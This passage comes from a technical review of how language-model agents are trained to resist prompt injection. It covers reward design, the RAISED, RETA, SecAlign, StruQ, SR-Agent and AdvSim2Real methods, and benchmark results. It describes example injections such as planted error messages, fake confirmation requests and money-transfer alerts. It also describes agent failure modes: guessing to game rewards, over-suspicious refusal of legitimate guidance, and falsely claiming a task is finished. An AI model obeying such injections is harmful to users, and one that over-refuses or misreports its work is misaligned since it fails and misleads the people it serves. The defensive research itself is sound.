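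The paper includes sample episodes in which GPT-5.6 keeps working after it meets an attack. In one, a planted error message contains an instruction to add a download command to a project's settings before running its checks. GPT-5.6 runs the checks directly and leaves the settings alone. A reward for safe completion should encourage this behavior, but all of these samples contain attacks, so they provide no evidence about clean episodes.

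### When an attack makes the task impossible

The argument for rewarding only safe completion depends on the agent still being able to finish the task. An attacker can prevent this, for example by deleting a verification email or replacing the account number on an invoice. The agent should then stop and tell the user what is wrong, but it earns no reward for doing so if only completion is rewarded.

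In group-relative training, an impossible task often has no effect, because every attempt fails and every advantage is zero. The agent then doesn't learn that stopping is better than leaking the code. The outcome is worse if an attempt succeeds by luck or fools the program that checks the result. Suppose seven attempts stop and report the problem, while the eighth correctly guesses the missing account number. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest report gets −0.38, so the update teaches the agent to guess.

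Developers mostly avoid the problem by keeping the training tasks solvable. ARLAS adds text to the page without removing any, and its developers kept only tasks that a larger model solved more than 20% of the time, to exclude those that lacked necessary information. When GPT-Red replaces an image in a tool response, the new image must preserve the facts and values that the user's task requires. These rules make it fair to require completion, but they also give the agent little practice at recognizing when to stop.

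Another solution is to give stopping a reward between those for success and failure. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender +1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for resisting the attack without completing the task, and −1 for carrying out the attacker's goal. When the task is impossible, the agent can then learn that stopping is better than obeying the attacker.

The disadvantage is that stopping can also pay on tasks the agent could have finished. Zhang and colleagues show that the average reward is

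$$1.2\,S - 0.8\,A - 0.2,$$

where $S$ is the rate of safe completion and $A$ is the attack success rate. An agent that always stops earns −0.2, so stopping pays when $0.8A$ is greater than $1.2S$, that is, when the agent is more than one and a half times as likely to obey the attack as to complete the task safely.

The attack share can matter again under this reward, but only if attacks succeed often enough. For an agent that completes 80% of tasks when no attack works, stopping never earns a higher average reward than continuing if attacks succeed 20% of the time. If they succeed 80% of the time, stopping earns more at attack shares above about 68%.

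About 75% of the training configurations in *CoER* were attacked, and every task had a solution that the researchers had verified as safe and complete. Training did not make the agent worse at clean tasks, as Qwen3.5-9B completed 77.9% of 157 clean tasks before training and 79.2% after reinforcement learning. An adaptive attacker succeeded 41.3% of the time before training and 25.8% after, while safe completion under attack rose from 39.6% to 54.8%. Even at the rates measured before training, attempting a task earned more reward on average than stopping, so the agent had little reason to refuse every task.

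Most of the improvement in security came afterwards, when the agent learned to imitate stronger models that had completed tasks safely. This lowered the attack success rate to 0.2% and raised safe completion under attack to 76.2%. The agent completed 80.5% of clean tasks. These figures are averages over three evaluations of a single training run. *CoER* does not compare different rewards for stopping, so we can't tell how much the −0.2 contributed.

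The separate rewards that He and colleagues use have a similar effect on impossible tasks. If no attempt completes the task, every attempt gets the same completion reward, so only the resistance reward distinguishes them, and it favors stopping over obeying. This also happens when the task is possible but too hard for the agent, so the agent may learn to stop on tasks it could complete with more skill.

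A developer could instead build some impossible tasks, label them, and give a reward of 1 for stopping and explaining the problem. Stopping on any other task would earn nothing. An agent that completes 80% of possible tasks would then earn more by stopping whenever it thought a task was more than 44% likely to be impossible. If ambiguous tasks were impossible more often in training than in use, the agent would stop too often, just as too many attacks during training can make it reject genuine emails.

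## Clean episodes that contain legitimate instructions

An agent rewarded for safe completion can still become over-suspicious and learn to ignore every instruction in its tool outputs if no training task depends on following one.

### The shortcut

The table compares two crude rules on four kinds of episode.

| What the tool outputs contain | Ignore every instruction | Follow every instruction |
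|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Task done | Task done |
| An injection | Task done | Attack obeyed |
| An instruction the task requires | Task left unfinished | Task done |
| Both | Task left unfinished | Attack obeyed |

If a training set has only the first two kinds of episode, an agent that ignores every instruction gets a perfect score. This stays true even if a developer adds enough clean episodes of the first kind to cut the attack share from 90% to 10%.

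Dhouib and colleagues argue that defensive training repeatedly pushes the model away from following injected directions but does much less to train it to follow legitimate directions from the same source. The model can then learn to use tool outputs only as information and never act on their guidance, which the researchers call a shortcut.

An agent that judges each instruction will make some mistakes, so training has to give it a reason to judge at all. Suppose it obeys an attack with probability $a$, acts on a required instruction with probability $g$, and otherwise performs as well as an agent that ignores all instructions. Judging loses a fraction $a$ of the attacked episodes and wins a fraction $g$ of the clean episodes that require an instruction, here called guided episodes. It earns more reward than ignoring when

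$$N_{\text{guided}}\; g > N_{\text{attacked}}\; a.$$

If a training set has 500 attacked episodes, attacks work 5% of the time and $g$ is 90%, the set needs at least 28 guided episodes. If attacks work 20% of the time, it needs at least 112. The condition doesn't depend on the number of ordinary clean episodes, so you can't tell from the attack share alone whether a training set meets it.

Some training methods are designed to teach something close to the shortcut. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), for example, treats external content as data that the model should process without taking instructions from it. Under that definition, an assistant should not act on an email's instruction to enter a code. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) disputes such definitions, because information that an agent discovers while working, such as an approval or an expired authorization, can legitimately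 change what it should do next.

Defensive training that pushes a model to ignore all outside instructions may not fully succeed. Meta SecAlign 70B solved 55% of the clean tasks in AgentDyn, where each task requires following at least one helpful outside instruction. Models already tend to follow sensible instructions before defensive training, and they may keep some of that tendency if no training example penalizes it in ordinary tool use.

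### How RAISED builds its episodes

RAISED, the method Dhouib and colleagues published in October 2026, adds the two missing kinds of episode. A frozen copy of the model generates each training task by writing a small simulated environment, three to six tools, a user request, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. The request gives a goal but not the steps, and tasks typically need three to eight tool calls that build on one another.

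The generation prompt can ask for several structures, three of which make the task depend on something a tool reveals:

- Surfaced guidance: the request leaves out a required step, and a tool output either states the step or points to where the agent can find it.
- Recovery or completion: a failed action returns a corrected target or another way to proceed, for example, or part of the request turns out to be unfinished.
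- Follow-through: an action seems to finish the task but returns a pending or partial result, so the agent has to continue.

Each generation prompt includes a request for surfaced guidance with probability 0.40, recovery or completion with probability 0.40, and follow-through with probability 0.35, and it can include more than one of these. When a prompt requests surfaced guidance, there is a 0.30 probability that the guidance must be worded like an injection, such as an authoritative notice that the agent does need to follow. These cases make up about 12% of all generation prompts.

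Dhouib and colleagues request each structure at these rates, but the shares in the finished dataset, which they don't report, may differ. Some structures produce more broken or unsolved tasks than others, so the researchers ran 50 pilot generations per structure for each model and chose rates that would give a reasonable balance.

Another structure, requested with probability 0.25, leaves out a value that only the user can supply. The agent should then do what it can and ask the user for the missing value. Without such cases, a model trained on the other structures might learn never to ask the user anything.

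The frozen model then attempts each task with its usual tool interface. For tasks that change something, the checking program must fail on the starting state and pass on the final one, which removes tasks already complete at the start. Further checks confirm that the task contains the requested structure. Dhouib and colleagues kept 10,000 solved episodes for each model.

The model writes the attacks only after that. It chooses a goal for the attacker and inserts injections into tool outputs that the agent read. Some goals need a tool that the original task lacks, such as one for sending money, so the software adds it to both the clean and the attacked versions. If the tool appeared only in attacked versions, a model trained on them could recognize an attack from the list of tools without reading the injection.

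When legitimate guidance is worded like an injection, a commanding tone also stops being a reliable way to tell attacks from useful instructions. Separate detectors learn from such clues too, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) counters this with clean twins of attacked examples and harmless text that resembles an attack.

### Matching the clean prediction

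During training, the student copy of the model reads an episode either clean or with its injections in place. Dhouib and colleagues set the injection ratio to 0.5, so about half the episodes are attacked. In both cases the student has to predict what the frozen model would have written after reading the clean version. For one episode, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big).$$

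Here $q_i$ is the frozen model's distribution over the next token at position $i$, and $h'_i$ is the text the student has read up to that point, with or without injections. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. To save storage, the software keeps the 256 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together.

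In the inbox example, suppose the frozen model gives a 95% probability to the token that begins the call to enter the code. A student that has become suspicious of emails gives it only 5%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the loss at that position is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65.$$

The student incurs this loss whether or not the attacker's message is in the inbox. The shortcut therefore increases the loss in both attacked and clean episodes, as long as the task requires the agent to act on guidance in a tool's output. By this reasoning, a higher injection ratio should cause less over-suspicion in RAISED than in a method that trains only on tasks without such guidance.

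The frozen model also limits what the student can learn. Because the student is trained to match the frozen model's predictions, it also learns to ask needless questions or choose the wrong tool on clean tasks where the frozen model does so. The checks remove only episodes that the frozen model failed to complete, so episodes that it completed clumsily remain.

### Results on Gemma

Dhouib and colleagues compare RAISED with SecAlign++, another name for the Meta SecAlign recipe. They trained their SecAlign++ models on 5,008 preference pairs made from single-turn instructions, with no tool calls. The table gives results for Gemma-4-12B, averaged over three training runs per defense.

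| Version of Gemma | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo utility under attack | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn benign utility | AgentDyn utility under attack | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

The two defenses block about the same share of attacks, but they differ on clean tasks. With SecAlign++, Gemma completes about ten fewer of AgentDyn's 60 clean tasks than it does without a defense, and with RAISED it completes one fewer. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, it completes seven fewer with SecAlign++ and one fewer with RAISED. The defenses differ by 14.4 points on AgentDyn, far more than the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 0.8 and 2.4 points.

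SecAlign++ did not make Gemma worse at using tools in general. Gemma scored higher after this training on four of five other tool-use benchmarks without attacks, rising from 55.9 to 66.0 on WorkBench, a test of office tasks. On the fifth, it fell from 57.0 to 56.0. This suggests that SecAlign++ damaged something that AgentDyn tests and the other benchmarks mostly don't, most likely the ability to act on outside guidance.

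AgentDojo fits this explanation less well. Li and colleagues counted only six AgentDojo tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it goes, but SecAlign++ lost about seven tasks overall. Even if it lost all six, at least one loss must have come from another kind of task.

The loss also depends on the model. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, SecAlign++ lowered benign utility on AgentDyn from 25.0% to 22.2%, a difference of less than two tasks, and slightly raised it on AgentDojo. On Qwen3.8-27B, it left benign utility on AgentDojo unchanged at 88.7% and raised it on AgentDyn from 66.7% to 70.0%. RAISED did slightly worse than SecAlign++ on clean tasks in both benchmarks for Qwen. Of the three models, only Gemma had a large loss when trained without legitimate instructions, and the results don't show why.

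### Tasks left unfinished

Dhouib and colleagues also present seven clean tasks that Gemma completed before training. Four come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and the researchers wrote the other three. Gemma completed none of the seven after supervised fine-tuning, three after SecAlign++, and all seven after RAISED. On four further tasks, Nemotron completed none after supervised fine-tuning, two after SecAlign++, and all four after RAISED.

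In one of the Gemma tasks, the user asks the agent to open a course for enrollment, and the tool returns an instruction to publish the syllabus first. The untrained model publishes it and opens the course. The SecAlign++ model asks the user whether to publish it, and the fine-tuned model asks the user to do it. In another task, an import fails and the service returns an instruction to retry with a different format setting. The SecAlign++ model retries successfully, but the fine-tuned model tells the user to retry.

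Some of these failures may reflect lost skill rather than distrust. In four of the seven Gemma tasks, the fine-tuned model claimed to have finished when it had not, for instance without ever reading the verification code. A distrustful agent would be more likely to stop or ask. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to write a confident final answer too early. Giving the same guidance in the user's request would help distinguish the two explanations, but Dhouib and colleagues don't report such a test.

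The counts don't measure failure rates either, because the researchers included only tasks that the untrained model completed and at least one defense failed. They say the examples show what the failure looks like but don't estimate how common it is, which would require data from agents in real use.

### Drift from the original model

Defensive training can also change a model's behavior on questions that involve no tools or attacks. To measure this, Dhouib and colleagues took 500 general questions that the original Gemma answered correctly. They fed those answers to each trained version and compared its predictions at each token with the original model's. All the versions trained on the same attacked tool-use episodes and differed only in the training objective. The table gives the average KL divergence per token, where zero means no change, after training on 5,000 and 10,000 examples.

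| Training objective | After 5,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Self-distillation, as in RAISED | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the answers the developer supplies, so if those come from another source, the model picks up some of that source's habits. DPO can cause drift even if the original model wrote the preferred answers, because its loss depends only on the margin between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The loss can therefore improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected answer from −11 to −20, the margin grows from 1 to 8, but the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely.

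Self-distillation has an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimizes the kind of divergence the table measures. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that drift caused the lost utility. Some drift may even help, since SecAlign++ did much better than the original Gemma on WorkBench.

The researchers also measured drift on agent tasks, using 88 pairs of clean and attacked AgentDojo contexts. They compared each model's prediction after reading the attack with the original model's prediction on the clean text. The divergence was 0.062 for SecAlign++ and 0.011 for RAISED. On 72 of those pairs, the two models were almost equally likely to begin the attacker's tool call, at 13.9% for SecAlign++ and 12.5% for RAISED. SecAlign++ therefore resists attacks about as well as RAISED, but its predictions differ more from the original model's.

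The amount of training also affects drift. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled SecAlign++ training on Nemotron from 313 to 625 updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 64.6 to 13.4. Every training pair contained an attack in both runs, so the drop in the MBPP score came from longer training, not a higher attack share.

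### The objective and the data

RAISED differs from SecAlign++ in both its objective and its training data, so the main comparison can't show which one protects benign utility. Dhouib and colleagues varied them separately in further experiments on Gemma. As an alternative to the generated episodes, they used Glaive, a public dataset of synthetic conversations with tool calls. They made attacked versions by inserting an unrelated instruction from another conversation into a random tool output.

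| Data | Objective | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDyn benign utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Generated | DPO | 82.2% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Generated, without the structures | Self-distillation | 80.8% | 56.7% | not reported |
| Generated | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 83.5% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

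On AgentDyn, replacing DPO with self-distillation adds 6.9 points with the Glaive data and 4.4 with the generated data. Replacing the Glaive data with the generated data adds 7.0 points under DPO and 4.5 under self-distillation, so the two changes help about equally.

The row without the structures comes closest to testing the shortcut argument. The model still generates its own tasks and attacks, but it is no longer prompted to include patterns such as a required step that appears only in a tool's output. Benign utility falls by 2.7 points on AgentDojo and 3.3 on AgentDyn, which removes most of the advantage over Glaive.

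The direction of the effect supports the argument, but its size amounts to two or three tasks on each benchmark. On AgentDyn, scores varied by more than two points between training runs, so the difference there could be due to chance. The AgentDojo scores varied less. The experiment also removed the patterns together, so it can't show whether guidance worded like an injection contributed to the effect.

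None of these experiments varies the injection ratio. Dhouib and colleagues list it once, as 0.5, in their training settings. RAISED therefore shows that an agent can train at this ratio without losing many clean tasks, but not that the ratio caused this result or that a different one would be worse.

The comparison between objectives may include a hidden change in attack share. The researchers say they held the inputs fixed, but also that DPO scored both answers with the injection present. If self-distillation kept its usual mix of clean and attacked episodes, the DPO models trained at an attack share of 100% and the self-distilled models at about 50%. Part of the apparent effect of the objective could then come from the clean episodes.

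### RETA: checking actions against the user's task

Legitimate instructions can also appear in attacked episodes. RETA, a method by He and colleagues, trains on AgentDyn tasks and gives separate rewards for resisting the attack and completing the task. Every episode in its reinforcement learning stage is attacked, but every AgentDyn task also requires following a helpful instruction, so an agent that ignores all instructions loses the completion reward.

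The agent first learns from written demonstrations. He and colleagues ran simple attacks against the undefended model and kept the episodes in which it completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The model then rewrote each episode so that it completed only the user's task. These demonstrations show an agent using what it needs from the tool outputs while rejecting the attack in the same outputs.

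Before each set of tool calls, a RETA agent writes out its reasoning. The judge model checks that the planned calls follow from the user's task alone and that the agent has identified any content in the latest tool output that tries to redirect it. RETA therefore checks the agent's next action rather than the legitimacy of each embedded instruction. The user's request is a good reference point because an attacker can reword the injection but can't change the request.

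In a separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning, He and colleagues measured the effect of including reasoning about whether an action serves the user. Fine-tuning on attacks without this reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's benign utility on AgentDojo from 61.9% to 49.5%, a loss of 12 tasks. With the reasoning, benign utility fell to 54.6%, a loss of seven tasks. Attacks that the model had not seen in training succeeded 19.6% of the time without the reasoning and 4.2% with it. The reasoning seems to make the agent safer and less likely to abandon clean tasks, although it did not fully prevent the loss of benign utility.

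The check on planned calls fits poorly with AgentDyn, because a call prompted by a tool's helpful instruction might fail it. The completion reward has a higher weight, so failing the task should usually lower the total reward more than failing the check. But if all the attempts in a group complete the task and resist the attack, only their reasoning scores can differ, and the update will favor the reasoning that the judge rates as relying least on the tool's instruction.

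It is hard to tell whether RETA agents avoid the shortcut, because He and colleagues trained them on AgentDyn but measured benign utility on AgentDojo. The trained Qwen model completed one fewer AgentDojo task overall, but its results changed more within individual suites. It completed four fewer of the 20 travel tasks and two fewer of the 21 messaging tasks, but four more office tasks and one more banking task. All eight defenses in the study scored below the undefended model on travel, so the undefended model may have been lucky there.

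### Attacks that imitate guidance

If an agent acts on legitimate guidance, an attacker can imitate that guidance. For example, when the user is changing a password, the attacker can inject a claim that the change requires one more confirmation, to be sent to a certain address. He et al. used an automated search to find injections in this style, including one that presented a money transfer as a critical alert the agent had to process in its current workflow.

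RAISED's training attacks are less closely matched to the task. The model that writes them is given the tool output and the available tools but not the user's request, so it has to guess the next step in order to imitate it. The test attacks were also fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues tried the adaptive PISmith attacker, but in most configurations it earned no reward and so could not learn. They do not treat this failure as evidence of robustness.

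The same text can be legitimate for one user and hostile for another. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* tests pairs of emails that share a professional-sounding body and differ in one clause. It runs each scenario with two user requests, one that permits only reading and one that permits action. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for detecting injections, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike an agent, a classifier given only the email cannot check what the user permitted.

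A developer could use this in training by pairing one tool output with two requests, one that authorizes the step and one that doesn't. An agent that ignored every instruction, or followed every one, would then fail on one of the two requests. But such attacks would more often fool an agent that judges each instruction, so training would need more guided episodes to keep judging worthwhile. If the attacks worked half the time, the earlier example with 500 attacked episodes would need at least 278 guided episodes instead of 28.

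## Attack shares reported by training projects

Researchers had to choose an attack share long before they trained language-model agents. In image classification, an attacker alters a picture slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, and developers respond by training the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave each clean picture and its altered version equal weight:

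$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, \hat{x}, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\hat{x}$ for the clean picture, $x$ for the altered one and $y$ for the correct label. The researchers first guessed one half, and it worked well enough that they did not try other values.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on altered pictures alone. In their SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues give the standard form of this approach:

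$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x \in C(\hat{x})} L(\theta, x, y)\Big]$$

The set $C(\hat{x})$ contains every picture the attacker could make from the clean picture $\hat{x}$, normally including $\hat{x}$ itself, since the attacker can leave it unchanged. The worst loss in the set is then at least as high as the loss on $\hat{x}$, so reducing the worst loss also limits the loss on the clean picture. The classifier therefore learns indirectly about clean pictures even at an attack share of 100%.

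Training against injections gives no such guarantee. SecAlign appends an instruction from another training example rather than searching for the worst possible injection, because a strong search method takes over 30 minutes per example. The attacked input therefore always contains an extra instruction, and a low loss on it doesn't limit the loss on the same input without that instruction. Some agent tasks also depend on an instruction in outside content, a case with no equivalent in pictures.

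### StruQ and SecAlign

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) also planned an even split. They trained two small base models on single exchanges, each containing an instruction and sometimes data. They left half the examples unchanged to preserve utility. In the other half, they added an instruction to the data, and in half of those cases they put a fake response before it so that the original task seemed finished. The target answer always addressed the user's instruction.

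The true attack share was lower than 50%, because an example without data has no place for an injection and stayed clean even if the software selected it. If a fraction $d$ of the examples has data, the share is $d/2$. In AlpacaFarm, the separate dataset that the researchers used for testing, 208 of 805 examples have data, or about 26%. A training set with the same makeup would have an attack share of about 13%. Half of the examples with data would still contain an attack, and that 50% is more relevant to false alarms because a model can raise a false alarm about data only when it receives some.

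The utility test has the same limitation. It measures how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of a reference model. Llama-7B scored 67.2% after ordinary instruction tuning and 67.6% after StruQ, while Mistral-7B scored 80.0% and 78.7% respectively, with a standard error of 0.7 points. About 74% of the test questions had no data, so if StruQ had spoiled one in ten answers to the questions with data, the overall score would have fallen by at most 2.6 points.

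StruQ varied the type of attack while keeping half the training examples unmodified. The table shows the results for Llama-7B, including the success rate of the strongest of six handwritten attacks.

| What the modified half contained | Utility | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 67.2% | 41% |
| An added instruction | 66.0% | 16% |
| A fake response, then an added instruction | 66.1% | 3% |
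| An even mix of those two | 66.0% | 0% |
| False separators, with a refusal as the target answer | 60.3% | 70% |
| An even mix of added instructions and false separators | 63.3% | 25% |

Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer with a rejection, such as "Invalid Delimiters", when false separators replaced the markers between the instruction and the data. The model then also rejected some clean examples, and its utility fell by 6.9 points. With half as many examples teaching it to refuse, utility fell by 3.9 points. False separators don't require a data field, so these versions may have modified more examples than the others. Still, the false alarms most likely occurred because the model learned to refuse.

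The StruQ paper also compares StruQ with BIPIA, a defense by Yi and colleagues that trained without clean examples. BIPIA lowered Vicuna-7B's utility from 53.9% to 26.0%. The StruQ researchers suspect that the missing clean examples contributed to BIPIA's weak security. They say that leaving clean examples out of StruQ made it more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks, but they give no figures. BIPIA differed in other ways, such as starting its new separator tokens from random values, which greatly reduced utility when the researchers tried it in StruQ.

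Like BIPIA, SecAlign trains only on attacked inputs. On a newer version of the same test, Chen and colleagues measured a utility of 62.9% for the original Vicuna-7B, 32.3% after BIPIA and 61.9% after SecAlign. On BIPIA's own test set, the strongest handwritten attack succeeded 36% of the time without a defense, 7% with BIPIA and never with SecAlign. An attack share of 100% therefore can't by itself explain why the model lost about half its utility after BIPIA.

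On another benchmark, StruQ reduced answer quality more than SecAlign, despite its lower attack share. A judge model compared each defended Llama3-8B-Instruct with the undefended version, so a score of 50 would mean answers of equal quality. SecAlign scored 46.6, while StruQ scored 18.9 because it often failed to answer the user's instruction. The two methods use different losses, and StruQ was designed for base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so this result isn't evidence that a higher attack share is better.

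SecAlign's developers tested how the model handles instructions in clean data by asking it to rewrite sentences that were themselves instructions. In the first 50 cases, the undefended model treated 16% of the sentences as text to rewrite, and the SecAlign model treated 52% that way. That is correct in a rewriting task, but the same behavior would be harmful in the inbox example if the assistant ignored the instruction to enter a code.

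### SR-Agent

StruQ and SecAlign train on single exchanges, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, plant injections in complete tool-use episodes. The agents they train are called SR-Agent, and they build the training data in four steps:

1. They take clean episodes by an expert agent and add an injection to each tool output with probability 0.5.
2. At each step, the model they want to train proposes three actions, some of which may obey an injection.
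3. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a short reflection that identifies the injection and explains why the expert's action is better than the unsafe proposals.
4. The trained model learns to write the reflection and then take the expert's action.

The dataset has 3,698 episodes based on 402 user tasks. The planned probability of an injection was 0.5, but only 37.8% of tool outputs carry one. The share of attacked episodes must be much higher, because episodes average about five tool outputs. If the injections were spread independently across outputs, around 91% of episodes would contain at least one. If some episodes were entirely clean and every output in the rest had a 50% chance of an injection, the share would be closer to 73%.

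Wang and colleagues trained three models on this data and tested them on AgentDojo.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% → 37.1% | 23.1% → 29.1% | 7.6% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8% → 51.6% | 50.5% → 46.7% | 17.0% → 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 50.5% | 50.6% → 49.2% | 10.9% → 0.8% |

After training on the same data with the same attack share, Llama completed nine more of the 97 clean tasks, while the larger Qwen model completed nine fewer and the smaller one seven fewer. Llama began with the lowest score, so it may have learned basic tool use from the expert episodes. The Qwen models already completed well over half the tasks and had less to gain from imitation.

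False alarms could also have contributed to Qwen's losses. The researchers gave the trained Qwen models a system instruction to identify prompt injection attempts while thinking, including in clean episodes. An agent told to look for attacks may find some that aren't there. The untrained Qwen models in the table didn't get this instruction. Adding it to untrained Qwen3-8B lowered ASR only from 17.0% to 14.8%, so it did little to improve security on its own.

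The injections may have been easier to recognize than real ones. Each began with one of 750 openings, such as a statement that all other agendas were canceled. Some of the text that followed was harmless, because the researchers also inserted 285 ordinary user requests from unrelated episodes. The expert never changed its action in response to the inserted text. An agent could therefore match the training targets by ignoring all inserted instructions, without judging whether they were malicious.

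Models trained on the same attacked episodes can differ greatly in security. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained another Qwen3-8B on the same episodes and expert actions but left out the reflections. They then trained an attacker against each version. The final attack success rate was 17.0% against the full method and 60.0% against the version without reflections.

### AdvSim2Real

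In SR-Agent, the injections are fixed before training. DMAST, a method for web agents, trains an attacker and a defender together but keeps the training tasks fixed, according to Hashmi and colleagues. In AdvSim2Real, which they published in October 2026, the tasks also change.

The agent is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that fills in web forms. A second model simulates the pages, and a third judges whether the agent completed the task. After the three clean rounds described earlier, the researchers freeze the task-writing model and train the agent for three more rounds against an attacker that learns alongside it.

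The requested mix of 50% new attacks, 25% old attacks and 25% clean tasks applies to these later rounds. The first of these rounds has no old attacks to use, and the software doesn't duplicate tasks to fill a quota. If nothing replaced the missing quarter, that round had two attacked tasks for every clean one, an attack share of about 67% instead of 75%. The rounds after it could also miss the requested mix if too few distinct attacks or tasks were available.

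The agent earns +1 for completing a task and −1 for failing. However, if an attack specifies a target action, a failure that avoids that action earns 0. Refusing an attacked task can therefore score higher than attempting it and obeying the attack. If 75% of episodes were attacked and every attack specified an action, an agent that always refused would average −0.25. An agent that attempted every task would do better, averaging at least 0.21 at the completion rates measured just before the attacks began.

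The table shows completion rates on 150 test tasks, with the rates under attack averaged over the three attackers saved during training.

| Stage of training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% |
| After clean round 1 | 78.00% | 54.74% |
| After clean round 2 | 77.11% | 55.41% |
| After clean round 3 | 79.33% | 54.34% |
| After attacked round 1 | 77.33% | 53.70% |
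| After attacked round 2 | 78.00% | 56.44% |
| After attacked round 3 | 81.33% | 57.48% |

In the first attacked round, clean completion fell by two points and completion under attack fell by 0.64 points. The attack share could be the cause, particularly since that round may have had no old attacks to steady training, but the evidence is weak. The drops amount to three clean tasks and one attacked task out of 150. Each figure averages three test runs of one trained agent, so the variation between runs shows how much that agent's attempts vary, but not how a second training run would turn out. Clean completion also fell by 0.89 points between the first and second clean rounds, when there were no attacks.

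The later rounds also don't fit the explanation that a 67% share caused the drop. If it had, the 75% requested for the next two rounds would probably have lowered clean completion further, but clean completion rose in both. The agent might have needed time to adjust to attacks, or the later rounds might have helped for reasons unrelated to the share. Hashmi and colleagues didn't train an agent with a different mix for comparison, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

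Some evidence suggests that starting to train on attacks lowers clean completion at first. In the separate run that skipped the clean rounds, clean completion fell from 74.89% to 71.56% in the first attacked round, then recovered over the next two. Completion under attack rose from 48.07% to 52.81% in the same round. The main run also had an early drop in clean completion, which strengthens the evidence, but both runs used the same requested mix. In the main run, the reward and the handling of training tasks also changed when the attacks began.

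The agent completed three more clean tasks at the end of the attacked rounds than at the start. It improved on tasks that required calculations and tasks that required applying rules written on the page, but completed about three fewer tasks across the other three kinds combined. Completion on tasks with rules rose from 82.96% to 86.67%, so the agent did not seem to learn to ignore everything written on a page. Because the agent needs the page's rules to complete these tasks, the benchmark is somewhat more informative about over-suspicion than one where the request contains every step.

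The completion rates are based on the judge model's assessments of tasks on simulated pages. In a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form, the agent from the end of the clean rounds completed only 44.44% of tasks. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agents from the attacked rounds in a browser. A two-point change in the simulator may therefore not mean a similar change in real use.

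### Requested, delivered and visible attacks

The 75% share in AdvSim2Real counts the tasks assigned to the attacker, but not all of those tasks show the agent an injection. In training, the attacker sees only the user's request and the first page, so it has to choose in advance the step at which its injection will appear. If the agent finishes before that step, the software passes no injection to the page simulator. The simulator also softens or omits some of the injections it receives.

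Hashmi and colleagues measured requests and visible text during testing. Unlike the attacker in training, the testing attacker watched the agent's progress and could wait for a good moment. The testing rates given earlier can therefore illustrate the size of the losses, but a developer can't use them to calculate how many attacks the agent met in training.

The distinction also affects measured robustness, because the attacker never requested an injection in some of the test episodes that count as attacked. In the episodes where it did, completion rose from 46.50% at the end of the clean rounds to 49.45% after the attacked rounds. Across all episodes, completion rose from 54.34% to 57.48%. Both of these rates are about eight points higher, but the gain is similar.

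An attack can also change the environment instead of misleading the agent. When Hashmi and colleagues compared clean and attacked episodes of the same task, the agent succeeded in the clean episode and failed in the attacked one in 29.1% of pairs. In 13.4% of those pairs, the agent took the same actions in both episodes and only its final message differed. In one example, the agent clicked the submit button, the simulated page showed a notice that it had blocked the submission, and the agent reported this to the user. If that happened in training, the reward would penalize the agent for an honest report.

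It is also unclear how much the attacked rounds helped against Kimi-K3, the attacker not used in training. Completion rose from 23.00% for the original agent to 29.67% after the first attacked round and 30.72% after the third. Most of the improvement had therefore occurred by the end of the first attacked round, when clean completion fell. But the researchers did not test the agent against Kimi-K3 after the clean rounds, before the attacked rounds began. Some or all of the initial gain could have come from practice at filling in forms, since clean training had already improved completion under the other attackers by more than six percentage points.

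### The reported shares side by side

The table covers these projects and three described earlier. SecAlign++ is the Meta SecAlign recipe as Dhouib and colleagues ran it. Clean performance means benign utility for agents and judged answer quality for the two text-only methods.

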